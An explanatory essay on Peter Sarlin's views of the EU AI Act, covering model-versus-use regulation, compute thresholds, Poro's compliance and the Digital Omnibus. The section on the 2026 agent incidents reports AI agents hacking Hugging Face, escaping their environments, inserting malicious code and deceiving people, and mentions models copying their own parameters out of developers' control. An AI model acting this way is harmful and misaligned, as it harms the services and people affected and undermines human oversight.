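# Peter Sarlin's views on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

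## Peter Sarlin and the law he comments on

Peter Sarlin is a Finnish machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur who co-founded Silo AI, a Helsinki company that the US chipmaker AMD bought in 2024. He comments occasionally on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. He accepts that AI needs regulation but wants the rules tied to what people use it for, industry by industry. In January 2024 he told Rene Rumberg, in *Peter Sarlin from Silo AI on building a European AI flagship*, that he had doubts about the Act's rules for foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT, because regulators would struggle to define these models and companies would struggle to comply. He also thinks Europe's success depends less on its rules than on its ability to build large digital companies, which is the theme of his September 2024 op-ed, AMD's *The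 AI Paradox*.

Nearly everything Sarlin has said about AI regulation comes from four interviews, two op-eds and a year-end letter, all between November 2023 and February 2025, and often he gives the subject only a sentence or two. The Act changed considerably over those months and has changed again since. He also changed employers, which affects how to interpret his comments.

### Career and interests

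Sarlin's early work was in financial supervision. His dissertation used neural networks to detect early warning signs of trouble in the financial system, according to forumNordic's *Peter Sarlin*. He told GOLD magazine, in *CEO Peter Sarlin on Silo AI's US$665m acquisition by AMD*, that he then helped the European Central Bank create its first models for financial-stability surveillance, some of which are still in use, and worked with the International Monetary Fund and several central banks. He did not connect this work to his preference for industry-specific rules when talking to Rumberg or to GOLD, though it may have influenced him, since banks have long had their own rulebook and supervisors.

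He and five co-founders set up Silo AI in 2017. The company built AI into other firms' products, such as steering support for Rolls-Royce, cancer diagnostics with Philips, and text processing for the insurer Allianz. From 2023 it also trained open language models for European languages, first Poro and then Viking. So when Sarlin made his best-known remarks on the Act, he ran a company that the new model rules would apply to. He could also hope to gain from them, because customers worried about regulation might choose Poro. In November 2023 he told VentureBeat, in *Silo AI unveils Poro, a new open source language model for Europe*, that his large customers were "quite concerned" about future regulation and about which models they would be allowed to use, and that Silo AI had put a lot of effort into making Poro compliant by design.

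AMD announced its purchase of Silo AI in July 2024 and completed it on 12 August, for $665 million in cash, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Sarlin stayed on as head of the unit, now AMD Silo AI, and as a corporate vice president of AMD. This changed his commercial interest, because AMD sells the processors on which companies train and run AI and gains from almost any growth in European AI that uses its hardware. Sarlin openly acknowledged the shift in early 2025, when he told The Innovator, in *Interview Of The Week*, that Silo AI still helped European companies build AI that they own and control, but "now obviously" with a focus on making them succeed on AMD's platforms.

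Zalando's March 2026 CV, *Prof. Dr. Peter Sarlin* (2026), dates the end of his time at Silo AI to 2026 and the start of his roles as founder and chairman of two new companies, QuTwo and NestAI, to 2025. He was therefore both an AMD executive and a founder for some months. QuTwo sells software that prepares large companies for quantum computing while running their AI work on today's machines. forumNordic valued its early design partnerships at more than €20 million, with customers including the fashion retailer Zalando and the Finnish financial group OP Pohjola. A company selling AI software to a bank has an ordinary commercial stake in the Act, because the law treats credit scoring as high-risk. It is not publicly known whether QuTwo will work on credit scoring.

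NestAI is harder to classify. When Nokia and the Finnish state fund Tesi put €100 million into it in November 2025, Evertiq's *Nokia partners with NestAI; NestAI raises €100 million for physical AI development* (2025) listed its fields as logistics, inspection, surveillance, security and defence. By the following summer, Nokia (2026) described it more narrowly, as an AI lab for defence with close to 200 engineers and scientists. Nokia described its product, NestOS, as an operating system for battlefield operations and named the Finnish Defence Forces among those NestAI works with.

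Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Act therefore does not cover NestOS when an army uses it. Because the exclusion applies only to exclusive use, the Act would cover a version that NestAI sold to a port operator for inspection or to a police force for surveillance. Judging by the 2026 description of NestAI, most of its business falls outside the Act, and Sarlin's defence work gives him little direct reason to want the Act lighter or stricter. It does give him a stake in digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to build and control the technology it depends on. Governments that take that aim seriously are NestAI's natural customers, and one of them is already an investor through Tesi.

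### How the Act works

The AI Act is a single law for all industries. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as extending the EU's existing product-safety rules to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and to treat AI as a "horizontal technology" that many separate sectors use. Most of the Act's duties still depend on what a system is for.

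The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The next level covers high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are safety components of a product, as in robot-assisted surgery, and others because they are used in decisions such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and granting loans. The Act places its heaviest requirements on these systems. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a company that supplies one must identify and address foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, govern its training data properly and keep logs of what the system does. The article also criticised late exceptions that could let some dangerous systems escape the high-risk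 category.

The third level carries only transparency duties. People must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine, and the companies behind generative systems must add machine-readable marks to the output. The Commission classes everything else, which is most of the AI in use, as minimal or no risk.

Sarlin doubts the part of the Act that covers general-purpose models, which it regulates separately from these risk tiers. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. In 2023, people called roughly the same thing foundation models. Developers must provide documentation and have a copyright policy regardless of how their models are used. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to pose systemic risk, have further safety duties.

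A company's duties under the Act depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If an employer buys CV-sorting software, the employer is the deployer, and the software company is the provider and has far more duties. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own trademark on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A US provider that sells in the EU has the same duties as a Finnish one.

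These definitions are relevant to Sarlin's interests while he ran Silo AI. If Philips sells a diagnostic device with software that Silo AI helped to write, Philips is normally the provider and has most of the duties, while Silo AI, as a supplier, mainly owes Philips information and assistance. Silo AI released the Poro model itself, so it is the provider in that case. The rules for uses, which Sarlin favours, would therefore have applied mostly to his customers, and the rules for models to his own company. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and he gave reasons for it that have nothing to do with Silo AI.

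Enforcement is also split between national authorities, which supervise AI systems, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

### Which text he was talking about

The Commission proposed the Act in spring 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and its draft dealt with uses of AI. Rules for general-purpose models came later, after critics objected that the draft did not address systems like GPT. Parliament, the member states and the Commission negotiated the Act from July to December 2023, according to the timeline in Huhtala (2024), *EU:n tekoälyasetus (AI Act) osa I*, a presentation for Finnish employers. Sarlin made his earliest relevant statement during these negotiations, around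 the end of August 2023, when the University of Turku and Silo AI announced a consortium to build open language models. He called for "trusted and secure approaches to independent base models" in the name of digital sovereignty, but did not mention the Act.

By November the rules for foundation models had become the main obstacle to a deal. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties, and Slaughter and May recall that the dispute over possible harm to European developers such as the French company Mistral nearly derailed the whole law. Sarlin gave the VentureBeat interview during this dispute. He spoke of customers who did not know what eventual regulation would look like, and at the time nobody did, including the negotiators.

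The last round of talks on the AI Act ended with a political agreement on 8 December 2023. On 29 December, Sarlin sent his year-end letter, now on AMD's site as *Our Journey Through 2023 and Predictions for AI in 2024*. He mentioned the Act without complaining about it, and wrote that compliance with the new legal frameworks "will have to be a priority for companies throughout the value chain".

The interview with Rumberg, for the Estonian start-up festival sTARTUp Day, followed in January 2024. It contains his fullest remarks on the subject and his only direct criticism of the rules on foundation models, which he called the "latest legislative addition". He said it remained to be seen exactly how the law would regulate them. Negotiators had reached a deal by then, but the member states did not endorse the final text until 2 February, and until then observers feared, as Verfassungsblog noted,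 that Germany, France and Italy would block it.

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. The same day, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE responded in *We have a European AI rulebook. What do companies do now?* (2024). It welcomed having one set of rules in place of 27 but said the Act would "add extra burdens" that companies outside Europe would not have. Sarlin was less certain about the Act's effect. In an op-ed for the Finnish business newspaper Kauppalehti, which his company adapted into English as Silo AI's *The EU elections, regulation and AI*, he wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the Act would slow down European software companies. The English version is undated, but he refers to Parliament's recent approval and wrote before the European elections that June.

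The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost none of its duties applied yet. *The AI Paradox* came out on 23 September and was also based on a Kauppalehti piece. In it, Sarlin granted that regulation "has a role" and asked for a simpler regulatory landscape for scale-ups, young companies past the start-up phase that are growing fast, but he did not name the AI Act. That November he told GOLD magazine that Europe needed a real single market and that fears of AI as an existential threat were premature. The Act was not his subject there either. He had just signed the petition for EU Inc, a proposal for one standard legal form that would let a start-up operate across all member states (The Next Web, 2025). The proposal concerns company law, so his support for it does not show what he thinks of the AI Act.

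Eight of the nine bans took effect in February 2025. At about the same time, a week before the AI summit in Paris, Sarlin told The Innovator that Europe should focus on "clear implementation of existing laws and relevant guidelines" and that he hoped for simpler rules for scale-ups. The duties for general-purpose models were due to take effect six months later.

They began to apply on 2 August 2025. On 20 August, AMD (2025) announced that AMD Silo AI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps providers show compliance. Sarlin headed the unit at the time, but the announcement is unsigned and does not quote him, so it does not show his opinion of the code.

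The Commission then proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act and other digital laws, on 19 November 2025 (Bertelsmann Stiftung, *Simplifying European AI Regulation*). The proposal's stated aim was to lighten the burden on citizens, companies and authorities while keeping standards high (European Commission, 2025). The part on the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It mainly delays the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when technical standards and guidance were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, and Slaughter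 and May warn that these could arrive before companies have good guidance. The Omnibus also added the ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026.

The rules for general-purpose AI models stayed on schedule. The Act's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, along with the transparency duties, so the AI Office can now fine providers of these models.

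Sarlin does not appear to have commented on any of this. His statements since the Omnibus proposal concern defence and sovereignty. In November 2025, he said in TelecomTV's *Nokia announces strategic partnership with, and investment in, NestAI* that he had founded NestAI partly to "safeguard Europe's sovereignty". In the Nokia release of July 2026, he praised technology "that Europe develops and controls". His one explicit criticism of the rules for foundation models therefore came a year and a half before any company had to follow them.

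## Why Sarlin prefers rules for uses to rules for models

Sarlin's doubts about the rules for foundation models start with how he defines AI. In a January 2024 interview, he told Rumberg that AI "isn't really a technology" and is better understood as a label for a set of different technologies with a common purpose. He gave examples as different as language models and the software that interprets cameras, radar and laser sensors in vehicles.

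Horizontal regulation, which covers AI as a technology across all industries, must first define AI. Sarlin considers that very difficult, and doubts that people can "even agree on what AI is". It is much easier to define what a program is for, because a regulator can tell whether software is used to sort job applications or read cancer scans without knowing how it works. He therefore favours "industry-specific, application-specific and use-case-specific regulation", and said he always had.

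This fits the way he talks about products. He told Rumberg that a self-driving car is a vehicle with AI in it, and that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot is GitHub with AI in it. Industries had their own rules long before the AI Act, and he sees AI as one more component of the products those rules already cover.

He then applied the argument to the Act and was fairly positive about it. He said it had been "taking good steps" towards regulating uses, and that having the rules settled would give companies more certainty. He criticised only the rules for foundation models, where he said the law has to define things that resemble systems and methods. He said this could make the rules harder for regulators to define and eventually for companies to comply with, but he did not ask for them to be removed. A year later, when the model rules were already law, he asked in The Innovator for clear implementation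 and guidelines "for all actors in the value chain", which would include model developers.

Sarlin's argument supports separate laws for separate industries better than it supports the use-specific half of the AI Act, which he praised. If nobody can agree on what AI is, that half has the same problem, because its high-risk duties apply only to "AI systems", which the Act also has to define. Ordinary industry law avoids this problem, since a rule for medical devices can require accuracy from any software, whether learned or hand-written.

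### Which risks he takes seriously

Whether to regulate models or uses also depends on where the danger comes from. If a model is harmless until someone puts it to a bad use, rules for uses are enough. Sarlin's view of risk fits this argument, though he did not make the connection himself.

Sarlin told Rumberg that existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, was not a relevant discussion "given the current state of technology", but added that nobody knows what future technology will be like. In November 2024 he told GOLD magazine that large language models would not become superhuman robots that take over the world, because they are trained on trillions of words and "the only thing they are doing is learning to predict the next token" (a word or a piece of one). The magazine's own summary of his view was "premature".

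He does want regulation of deception. He told Rumberg that AI now passes the Turing test, meaning people can no longer tell whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. He expected this to produce a vast amount of information whose accuracy and purpose nobody could judge, and said the risk "needs to be regulated".

The Act's transparency duties to disclose chatbots and mark AI output cover a good part of this. For example, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks won a delay for their high-risk systems but still had to disclose chatbots to customers from August 2026. The duties do less to reduce the flood of unreliable information, because a propagandist, unlike a company that wants to keep its customers, has every reason to remove the marks.

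These duties are also the same in every industry. A bank's chatbot and a shoe shop's chatbot must both identify themselves as AI. The Act therefore uses a horizontal rule for the one risk Sarlin singled out for regulation, and it is hard to see how industry-by-industry rules would work better, because machines can deceive people in any industry. The disclosure rule still fits the broader version of his preference, because it regulates a use (talking to people) and not the method.

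### How the law ended up defining a model

Sarlin was right that regulators would find models hard to define. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on whether the model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. The definition also mentions self-supervision, a training method in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, but only as a typical case.

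In July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, the European Commission acknowledged in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the definition lacks specific criteria a company could use to check its own model. It wrote that a precise list of the necessary capabilities is "not feasible" and chose a test based on computing power instead. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

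The Commission calls computing power "an imperfect proxy", but the measure has the advantage of combining a model's size and the amount of training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The draft proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, and the final guidelines raised it tenfold, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explained that the draft figure was based on smaller models built by non-commercial groups for research, which it did not think the Act should cover.

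The new line is meant to match a typical model with one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but the match is rough. In the Commission's own examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the line, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with only 600 million is above it, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

The guidelines therefore allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the line can be. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Still, most developers can now find out roughly where they stand with one multiplication. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201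 models at this level of computing power and another 126 that might reach it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The training total is harder to calculate here because it has to include all the computing that improved the model. The Commission's guidelines count the computing a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, even data it then throws away. They leave out failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a smaller one. Two equally capable models can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold.

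The threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient and more companies can afford large runs. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The European Commission put a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it had still not committed to a change, and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission can change the figure without reopening the Act, but its *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended up to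 27 July 2026, still gives it as 10²⁵.

All this supports Sarlin's worry about definitions. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, the part of the Act he preferred, by a year or more, while the model rules took effect on schedule. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the high-risk duties are heavier and affect many more companies. Still, the delay suggests that regulators have most of their work left to do even when they know what a system is for.

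### What the rules require of Poro

Silo AI's own model, Poro 34B, is a good test of the other half of his prediction, that companies would struggle to comply. AMD's *Europe's Open Language Model Poro* (2024) gives its size as 34.2 billion parameters and its training data as one trillion tokens. For a language model of this kind, the Commission's guidelines approximate the training computation as

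C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens used in training. For Poro this gives 6 × 34.2 billion × 1 trillion, or about 2.05 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is twice the threshold for a general-purpose model. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, and an error of that size would not bring Poro below the threshold. Poro also writes English, Finnish and computer code and translates between the two languages, so it would be hard to call it a narrow tool. Its training compute is about a fiftieth of the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach that threshold with a model of the same size, Silo AI would have needed almost 49 trillion tokens.

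The duties depend on these two lines and on whether the model is open, meaning anyone may download and reuse it under a free licence. The table combines the rules from the European Commission's *Article 53* page and *General FAQ*.

| Duty of the provider | General-purpose model | Open general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
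| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

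Poro appears to qualify for the relief for open models, because Silo AI released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Silo AI would still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and would have a general duty to cooperate with the authorities. The policy and summary are not due yet. Silo AI finished training Poro in February 2024, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms that providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They also do not have to retrain an old model where that is impossible, or recover lost information about its data where that would be a disproportionate burden, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps.

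Silo AI's customers are even less exposed. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Poro, that would mean training the whole model on more than 330 billion further tokens, far more than a company would normally use to adapt a model to its own documents. Even then, the company would only have to document its own changes.

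So complying looks manageable for the model Sarlin knew best. He could not have known this in January 2024, before the final text and well before the guidelines. His concern applies more to developers near the systemic-risk threshold, where the calculation is harder and the extra duties are much heavier.

### The case for regulating developers

Sarlin's approach puts most of the responsibility on the companies that apply AI, even though they cannot fix some faults in the models they use. For example, a small firm that builds hiring software on a large company's model can test how the model ranks applicants and filter its output. But if the firm can only access the model over the internet, it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model to remove a bias. Only the developer can do that, and a single fix would apply to every product built on the model. Without rules for developers,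 hundreds of small firms would each have to look for the same fault and work around it.

They would also carry the legal risk. The maker of a high-risk system must show that it has governed its training data properly, which is difficult if another company chose the data and won't describe it. A large bank may be able to get the information by contract, but a start-up with twelve employees has little bargaining power.

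The Act's model rules are partly an answer to this problem. Developers must give the companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' limits and meet their own duties under the Act. Those companies can complain to the AI Office if a developer breaks the rules. Seen this way, rules for models help make rules for uses workable. Silo AI stood to benefit from the model rules whenever it built another developer's model into a customer's product.

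Sarlin could reasonably reply, though he has not done so publicly, that a company using an open model like Poro can test and retrain it itself, so it depends much less on the developer. The Act reflects this by dropping the documentation duties for open models. But public parameters don't show what was in the training data, and many small firms lack the expertise to test a model. For these firms, the exemption shifts some of the work back onto them.

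### The agent incidents of 2026

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Sarlin's position came in the summer of 2026. In July an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that this happened days before the Commission gained its powers to enforce the model rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, later said that agents had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

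None of this was an existential catastrophe, and Sarlin had limited his claim to the technology of early 2024, so the incidents don't show that he was wrong about those models. They do undermine the reason he gave in GOLD magazine. "Predicting the next token" describes how a language model is trained, and we can infer little from it about what the model can do afterwards. An agent that breaks into a website also does it by producing tokens, which a computer then runs as commands. Sarlin himself had told Rumberg that models develop broader capabilities as they learn to predict words, which supports this objection. His point about deception was stronger, but he was thinking of people who cannot recognise a machine, and requiring companies to label their chatbots does not stop an agent from lying.

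The incidents are an even bigger problem for a system that regulates only uses. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that some of them happened during testing, before any hospital, bank or employer had used the model. Rules for AI in medicine or hiring would not have applied. General laws on hacking and liability might have applied, but usually only after the damage was done.

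The EU has relied on the model rules instead. In October Virkkunen said that Europe was well equipped because the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of the most capable models (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The Commission's guidelines partly support her claim. They count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and the serious incidents that developers must report include a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control. In late August the Commission asked several developers about their safety practices. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

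It is less clear how well this will work. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act, but scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models kept for internal use. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. According to Uuk's November summary, an open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties still rely on what developers say about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims.

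Sarlin's point about definitions still holds, but it matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic than it did for Poro. The difficult cases are small or specialised models near a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most powerful models in the world, and a regulator can tell that these are general-purpose models without a perfect definition.

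## Compliance costs, legal certainty and the building of companies

Sarlin's spring 2024 op-ed is about who pays for regulation. In Silo AI's English version, he argued that AI creates value and earns money only as part of a product, such as driver assistance, product recommendations or web search. Much of that money goes to the company that makes the product, and its home country benefits too. The company's lead grows because the AI learns from every use. If Europeans only became good at using ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, most of the economic benefit would go elsewhere.

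Sarlin concluded that regulating AI mostly means "regulating companies with software products", which Europe "desperately" needs for growth. He didn't use this to argue against the AI Act, and he left its effect on these companies open. He asked for rules that support innovation as well as safety, and said Europe had to build digital products "irrespective of the regulatory environment".

The op-ed shows which companies bear the cost of AI rules, but not how high the cost is. Product recommendations and web search are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Driver assistance is less clear, because cars already need official approval before sale, and BMW said in the Bertelsmann Stiftung study that it did not know when or how the Act's requirements would become part of that procedure.

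Foreign companies have the same duties when they sell in the EU, so the Act doesn't favour them directly. But a European start-up usually finds its first customers at home and has to comply from the start, while an American one can grow large in the US before it spends anything on compliance.

### Why a costly law can still help investment

In the January 2024 interview, Rumberg asked Sarlin whether Europe would fall behind because it wanted to regulate AI more than other regions did, especially Asia. Sarlin answered that Europe needed clarity and that having the rules in place would let companies "have more certainty when they make investment decisions".

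A law that raises a company's costs can still make it more willing to invest, by making those costs predictable. Suppose a product will cost €400,000 to develop and bring in €700,000, and complying with the law will cost €200,000. The company will make €100,000, so it goes ahead. Now suppose the law is unfinished, and compliance will cost either nothing or €400,000, with equal odds. The average cost of compliance is still €200,000 and the average profit from building now is still €100,000, but half the time the company loses €100,000. If it waits for the final rules, it can build only if compliance turns out to be free. It then makes €300,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, or €150,000 on average. Waiting is therefore more profitable, unless a competitor takes the market in the meantime.

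So Sarlin could worry about the burden on software companies and still welcome a finished law. But a finished law helps companies only if they can tell what it requires. By early 2025 the Act was final, and he asked in The Innovator for clear implementation.

Companies still lacked that clarity in autumn 2025. Several told the Bertelsmann researchers that they could not work out which risk category their products belonged to. Customers were unsure too. Tiplu, a German medical software company, described tenders that required a product to meet all legal requirements that might apply to it, now or in future, even when the product was a tool that helps doctors write letters and is not a medical device. Companies that prepared early also felt at a disadvantage, because competitors could ignore the Act while nobody enforced it.

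The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which gave companies more time but also rewarded those that had waited. Those companies may reasonably expect another delay before the new dates. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation, had warned in the study that a postponement would lead to "the same discussions a year later".

### Estimates of the cost

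*AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) gives the most detailed figures. It surveyed 113 AI start-ups in six EU countries in October and November 2022, when the Act was still a draft. Between 33% and 50% expected their main product to be high-risk, while the European Commission had assumed that 5–15% of AI systems would be. Only 63 answered the question about cost. Half of those expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly a fifth expected to pay more.

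That range was the Commission's own estimate. The survey gives little reason to think the Commission had underestimated the cost per company, but it suggests that many more companies would have to pay. The cost is also largely fixed. €250,000 is a quarter of the annual budget of a start-up that spends €1 million a year, but 0.25% of the budget of a company that spends €100 million. One French start-up replied that it couldn't estimate the cost because it had four employees and nobody in charge of quality.

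A German company that builds AI to order feared that compliance costs could threaten its existence, because it would have to repeat the work for each product. Silo AI had a similar business, with more than 200 projects by late 2024, but it was less exposed because its customers usually sold the finished product and had most of the legal duties.

There are good reasons to treat these figures with caution. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, ran the survey with start-up centres and national AI associations, whose members would have to pay for compliance. The foreword argued that the debate on regulation was badly unbalanced. Liebl and Klein acknowledge that they reached only a fraction of Europe's AI start-ups and did not check how well respondents understood the Act. About a third of the start-ups had not familiarised themselves with it before the survey. The final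 Act also has exceptions that respondents could not take into account, such as one for some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task.

The results are also more mixed than the survey's summary suggests. About half the start-ups expected the Act to slow their AI development, but around 16% expected it to help their business. The share considering leaving the EU or giving up AI is 16% in the summary but about 12% in the body of the report.

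One case in the survey complicates Sarlin's preference for industry-specific rules. A healthcare start-up was developing software to predict dangerous rises in brain pressure among intensive-care patients. It expected to pay €300,000–400,000 for certification under the existing medical-device rules, more than most respondents expected to pay for the AI Act, and to wait about 12 months before the assessment could begin. The company was considering leaving medicine for music software because it could not afford to comply with a second set of rules. Industry rules can be as expensive as horizontal ones, and a small company is worst off when it has to follow both separately.

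The Bertelsmann study supports this point. It drew on interviews in September and October 2025 with 15 companies and civil-society organisations, and on a workshop with 15 participants. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlapped with the risk-management rules German banks already follow. N26 wanted lawmakers to add only the missing parts, such as human oversight, to the banking rules. This would give Sarlin much of the industry-specific regulation he wants and save money without weakening protection.

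The study is less useful for estimating the size of the burden. It chose participants for their variety, so the answers can't show how common a problem is, and some of the answers are mixed. The head of research at Empion, which develops AI for recruitment, said the Act's requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that much of the documentation was simply good engineering, but she also called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies. The German AI Association supported the study and had also contributed to the 2022 survey, so the two are not fully independent.

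Both sources report what companies expected to happen. The high-risk duties have not begun, so nobody can yet measure the cost of complying with them. For now, the evidence supports Sarlin's decision to treat the Act's effect as an open question better than it supports confident predictions of harm.

### The Omnibus and the founders' letters

Sarlin's clearest request to lawmakers was for simpler rules for scale-ups. The Commission's Omnibus proposal came close by extending some of the Act's support for small and medium-sized companies to small mid-caps, which have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. KIBV (2026), a position paper from the German AI Association, called small mid-caps a critical group that the original Act had left out. The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies, also welcomed the change as relief for fast-growing AI companies.

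Silo AI had more than 300 AI experts in January 2024, above the EU's limit of 250 employees for a medium-sized company. By headcount, it was already too large for the original support but would have qualified as a small mid-cap.

The Omnibus did less to meet Sarlin's request for clear implementation, since postponing a deadline doesn't clarify what a company has to do. It also didn't address the national differences outside AI law that make it hard to grow across Europe. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the final amendment as neither a suspension of the Act nor a wholesale deregulation. Sarlin had asked for change on roughly that scale.

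Other business leaders wanted more. In June 2023 a large group of European executives warned in an open letter that the draft Act would damage the continent's competitiveness. Sarlin is not listed as a signatory. Two years later, close to 30 founders and investors sent a letter asking the EU to pause the whole rollout (Sifted, *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout*, 2025). Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it after Sweden's prime minister called for a pause. The signatories Sifted named include Anton Osika of the coding company Lovable and Steffen Tjerrild of the video company Synthesia, but not Sarlin.

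The founders said a pause would allow time for "a workable implementation plan", so they shared Sarlin's concern about unclear rules. But they wanted the law to wait until it was workable, whereas he had asked five months earlier for clear implementation of existing laws. The EU later delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but those for general-purpose models took effect a month after the letter. Similar protests continued after that, and Vestbee's *EU AI Act takes effect, and startups push back* (2025) described warnings from founders, including at the French model developer Mistral, that the Act could drive talent abroad.

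Sarlin's absence from these letters is weak evidence of his views. In 2025 he was a corporate vice president of a US chipmaker, which may have limited what he could sign, and it isn't known whether anyone asked him to sign. In his own statements, which are better evidence, he never calls for a pause and consistently treats regulation as a secondary problem.

### What he puts ahead of regulation

Sarlin thinks Europe's main problem is that it has too few large digital companies. In his September 2024 op-ed, *The AI Paradox*, he cited two figures from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness: only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European, and Europe's share of global technology revenue fell from 22% to 18% in a decade. He asked for simpler regulation, more investment from institutions such as pension funds, money for a few very ambitious projects instead of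 many small ones, and closer links between universities and industry.

He also wants a real single market, which is why he signed the EU Inc petition for one legal form of company across the EU. The AI Act already does something similar for AI, because it sets one law where the EU might otherwise have had 27 national ones. The software company SAP told the Bertelsmann researchers that it preferred this to the United States, where each state makes its own rules. But a Finnish start-up expanding to Cyprus or Germany still has to deal with differences in company law. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) similarly argued that Europe should cut the red tape that hinders start-ups across the single market and leave AI safeguards alone.

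Sarlin told GOLD magazine that the ambitious projects, which he calls "moonshots", are the only way to attract talented people, who want to test themselves on the hardest problems. He added that money usually follows. "Capital markets are global", he said, so a good enough project will find private funding. He was less optimistic in his op-ed two months earlier, where he asked European institutions to fill a funding gap for companies in later stages of growth. The two views are compatible if the missing money comes from abroad, but then foreign investors may end up owning the company.

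Sarlin has put his own money into keeping researchers in Finland. In January 2025 his foundation announced that it would fund 13 professorships at Finnish universities and the Finnish branch of ELLIS, a European network for AI research. He chose permanent posts because short contracts force young researchers to keep looking for the next job, often abroad, and because good professors bring in further funding and build research groups. This long-term investment doesn't solve the problem he described in *The AI Paradox*, that Europeans "excel at inventing, but struggle to commercialize".

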